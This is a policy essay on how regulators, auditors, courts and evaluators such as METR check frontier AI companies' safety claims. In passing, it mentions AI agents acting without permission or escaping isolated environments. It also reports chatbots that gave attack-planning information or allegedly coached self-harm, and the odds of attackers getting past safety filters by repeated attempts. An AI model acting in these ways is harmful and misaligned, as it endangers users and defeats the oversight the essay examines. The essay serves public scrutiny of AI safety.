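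Finally, the trials have to represent real use. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of GovAI, who judged from recent hacking incidents that companies' published evaluations may not have reflected where their models were used. Tests drawn from ordinary use are also a poor measure of how a safeguard holds up against attackers, who choose their requests carefully and can keep trying. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 independent attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting past it.

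Even if a type of catastrophe has never happened, a company can make checkable claims about the steps that might lead to one, such as how often its filters miss a dangerous request.

### Who controls the evidence

A precise claim is of little use if the company decides which evidence others see. The table lists five kinds of check, roughly from weakest to strongest. The audit entries describe financial auditing, and the approval entries describe American drug regulation.

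| Check | Who chooses the evidence | Who can publish | Who pays | What can follow a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | The company | The company | The company | A fine, up to $1 million per violation in California |
| Invited evaluator | The evaluator, from what the company agrees to show | The evaluator, after any redactions | Donors or the company | Public criticism |
| Compulsory audit | The auditor | The auditor gives an opinion, which the company publishes | The company | Penalties for the company, and sometimes for the auditor |
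| European AI rules | The company, but the regulator can demand more and test the model | The company, mostly in summary | The company, for its own tests | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Approval before release | The company, under rules the regulator sets | The company and the regulator | The company, partly through fees | Refusal or withdrawal of approval, or prosecution |

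### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, and forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties.

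This rule works best against definite claims. If a company says it ran a test that it never ran, the attorney general can use the company's records to prove the statement false. A rating of "low" is much harder to disprove, because the company can say that it honestly held a reasonable opinion. The law may therefore encourage companies to be vague, since publishing a number gives the state something to refute. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small for the companies concerned. SB 53 treats a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

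SB 53 also prohibits retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger to the public or a violation of the law. This protection could matter more than the fines. The emails about Purdue's withdrawal data became public only through litigation, years after staff wrote them, but a protected employee could report a similar decision within days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's.

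Reporting deadlines help only if a company notices the incident. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the earliest of Anthropic's hacking incidents happened in April 2026, but the company found them in late July, when a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search its records. A 72-hour deadline that started in July would have made little difference.

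### METR at Anthropic

An outside evaluator can find evidence that a company missed or left out. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the private evidence METR used, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

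Anthropic widened this access on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators nearly the same access as an employee and lets them publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

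*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but can require it to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may describe the redactions in public and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

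METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, had much broader redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions may have been broader because METR had started the work on 12 August, before the October announcement. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

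*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows what METR's access added. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this figure more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's public claim was defensible, but it was more reassuring than "about two, and possibly more" would have been. METR could test the claim only because it included a number.

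METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have had no reason to publish this disagreement.

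Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust. Most of the team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark evidence alone gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR modelled the difficulty of the tasks. METR acknowledged that the redactions made readers rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Six weeks earlier, Cotra had argued that readers should be able to form their own views from the evidence.

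How much a company redacts from an assessment may depend on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined the danger of agents acting without permission inside the companies. It states that, except where noted, the redacted information was not important to the evaluators' conclusions. A company may redact more from an assessment of how quickly it improves its models, because those details are much more valuable to competitors.

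Outsiders can run a few checks without a company's invitation. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the GAO covertly tested four chatbots in 2026 and obtained from each one information it considered viable for planning attacks.

### Audits required by law

Anthropic invited METR, but an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

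An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, and so could discover that it skipped a test or released a model without the safeguards its framework required. But an audit against the company's own framework is only as demanding as the framework. Responsible Care certification had a similar weakness, because it covered chemical companies' management systems and not their emissions.

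Who hires the auditor also matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers randomly selected a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less. AI audits could copy all three measures, although a judgement about a model's intentions is much harder to recheck than a pollution reading.

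### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale accidents and misuse. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

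Signatories must explain in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must not go ahead with a model whose risks fail that test. They send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, with the evidence for their decision. In most cases they must also let independent evaluators test the model. The public sees much less, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where that would help others assess or reduce the risks.

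The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These powers are much stronger than California's, partly because the Commission can examine the evidence behind a published claim without first proving the claim false, and because the possible fine rises with turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, it can reach $600 million.

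The code still leaves the choice of limit largely to the company. It asks for measurable tiers of risk, but a company may define these by what a model can do, without giving a probability of harm. The AI Office could challenge a limit it finds too loose. Whether it does depends on its staff and its willingness to confront large American companies.

### Approval before release

Under all these systems, a company can usually release a model first and argue about its safety later. If a model needs approval before release, unresolved doubts delay it, which gives the company a reason to resolve them. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires such approval for frontier models.

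In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that governments, academics and public-interest groups should help set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and that a developer whose model approaches one should be ready not to release it. They point out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety. In 2025, Google reported that one of its models had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. Google alone had decided where to set the level, whether the model had reached it and what to do next.

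Drug approval shows that this power is valuable but not sufficient. The FDA refused to let Purdue claim that OxyContin was better than ordinary oxycodone, but approved a label with an untested statement about abuse. A regulator for AI would have less evidence to judge by, because no clinical trial can measure the chance that a model will escape human control. Developers also update their models far more often than drug companies change a medicine, so a regulator would have to decide which updates needed a new review, and a delay could deprive people of benefits.

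### Investigations and lawsuits

American authorities can act against misleading safety claims without a special AI law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can pursue deceptive business practices of any kind. As Brinsa explains, the agency asks whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. This second rule is especially useful for AI. If a company tells customers that its agents run in an isolated environment, the FTC can ask what the company had checked when it made the claim, without waiting for an agent to escape.

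The FTC began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. The investigation does not itself establish that any company broke the law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October the FTC had issued legally binding demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month.

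On 14 October, eight states separately sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI undermined safety for profit while misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. The states also allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others.

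The states will have to prove these allegations in court. OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also says it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry and "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). All the incidents may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards. That could affect what a court orders OpenAI to change, but it would not make earlier statements true. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of technology, has said that some of the newer protections do not work as intended.

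California sued OpenAI separately in November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public.

The word "adequate" may complicate the eight states' cases, because people can disagree about how much testing is enough. It would be easier to prove that OpenAI described a particular test inaccurately or concealed a known danger. Lawsuits can uncover such evidence, as they did with Purdue, but they are slow. Purdue pleaded guilty 11 years after OxyContin went on sale.

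### Objections to outside checks

Evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. He wrote a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms of the arrangement, but those terms still depend on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners if it dislikes their findings.

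METR has some financial independence. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It also says that AI companies have given it access to their models and provided tokens, the units in which they sell use of the models. Its public disagreements with Anthropic are better evidence of independence than its funding, but they are less reassuring than they look because they have done Anthropic little harm so far. The real test of METR's independence would be a finding that a valuable model was too dangerous to release. A legal right of access would protect evaluators in such a case, and having several competing evaluators would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one.

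Liability may also make companies less candid. Anthropic revealed embarrassing facts about its models that it did not have to disclose, but a company that expects lawsuits may investigate less or write less down. Companies could also become less candid with evaluators. According to Brinsa, the FTC plans to request information from METR, so a company might treat everything it shows METR as potential evidence against it.

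SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith, and lawmakers could add stronger protection for prompt disclosure. American pilots, for example, can usually avoid a penalty if they quickly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA. The protection should not extend to companies that hide what they know. Removing all liability would also discourage candour, because a candid company would get bad publicity while a secretive rival kept its customers.

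Checks require money and expert time. METR spent 11 weeks assessing research speed at one company, without testing the unreleased models itself. Agents' logs are also hard to review, and Gioino quotes Chan calling the AI tools that investigators used for this "super, super unreliable". At an assumed $1 per trial, testing would cost $3,000 to support a failure rate limit of 1 in 1,000 and $3 million to support 1 in a million. A company with revenue above $500 million can afford to spend $3 million testing for a serious harm. Small developers could not pay that for every kind of failure, which is a good reason to exempt them from the most demanding rules unless their models are unusually dangerous.

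Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer, because publishing some evidence would cause harm. For example, a detailed account of how to defeat a filter would help attackers. Anthropic gave a different reason for its November redactions, saying they removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This reason deserves some weight, since faster rivals could increase the total risk. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how much evidence the company withheld for each purpose. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

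A regulator could review such evidence in confidence, as the FDA does with trade secrets. SB 53 already lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A regulator could also set a date for publication, because details that would help a competitor today may be harmless in two years.

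### Catching a change in tolerance

Most of these checks are meant to catch false statements, but a company can raise the level of risk it accepts without making one. When Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, it announced the change and explained why. The FTC would not consider an accurate announcement like this deceptive, and an auditor could find that the company fully complied with its new policy.

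To detect a tolerance shift, somebody has to compare the accepted level of risk before and after. California's SB 53 makes part of this possible by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If xAI removed its capability thresholds today, as it did in 2025 without a clear explanation, it would have to publish its reasons, but the state could not reject the change merely because those reasons were poor. The European AI Office also receives companies' frameworks, and it could compare each version with the last and object to a looser one. If METR kept its access for several years, it could record and compare how much evidence of danger Anthropic had accepted at each release.

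To detect a change in how much risk the public tolerates, an independent body would have to repeat a survey that measured perceived and accepted risk separately, because documents would not reveal the change.

Requiring a regulator's approval before release guards more directly against a shift in the risk limit, because the company no longer sets it. Companies will have strong reasons to lobby the regulator to change the limit, but the regulator could refuse.

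Legislators have already begun to define such a limit. SB 53 classifies a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but it does not set an acceptable probability for such an incident. New York's abandoned ban on models with an "unreasonable" risk would have let courts decide this case by case. The eight states' lawsuits might have a similar effect. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of them ask for limits on developing self-improving AI unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the AI is aligned with human values. A judge would then have to decide how convincing the demonstration must be, with little scientific agreement to rely on and only one company in court.

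A specialist regulator seems better suited to setting the limit, with elected legislators deciding the broad level of protection. Newman and colleagues recommend that many groups deliberate on the thresholds, which should include a margin of safety for uncertainty. The regulator would need technical help from developers, who have most of the data, but it should not let them draft the limit. DuPont staff helped draft West Virginia's limit for PFOA.
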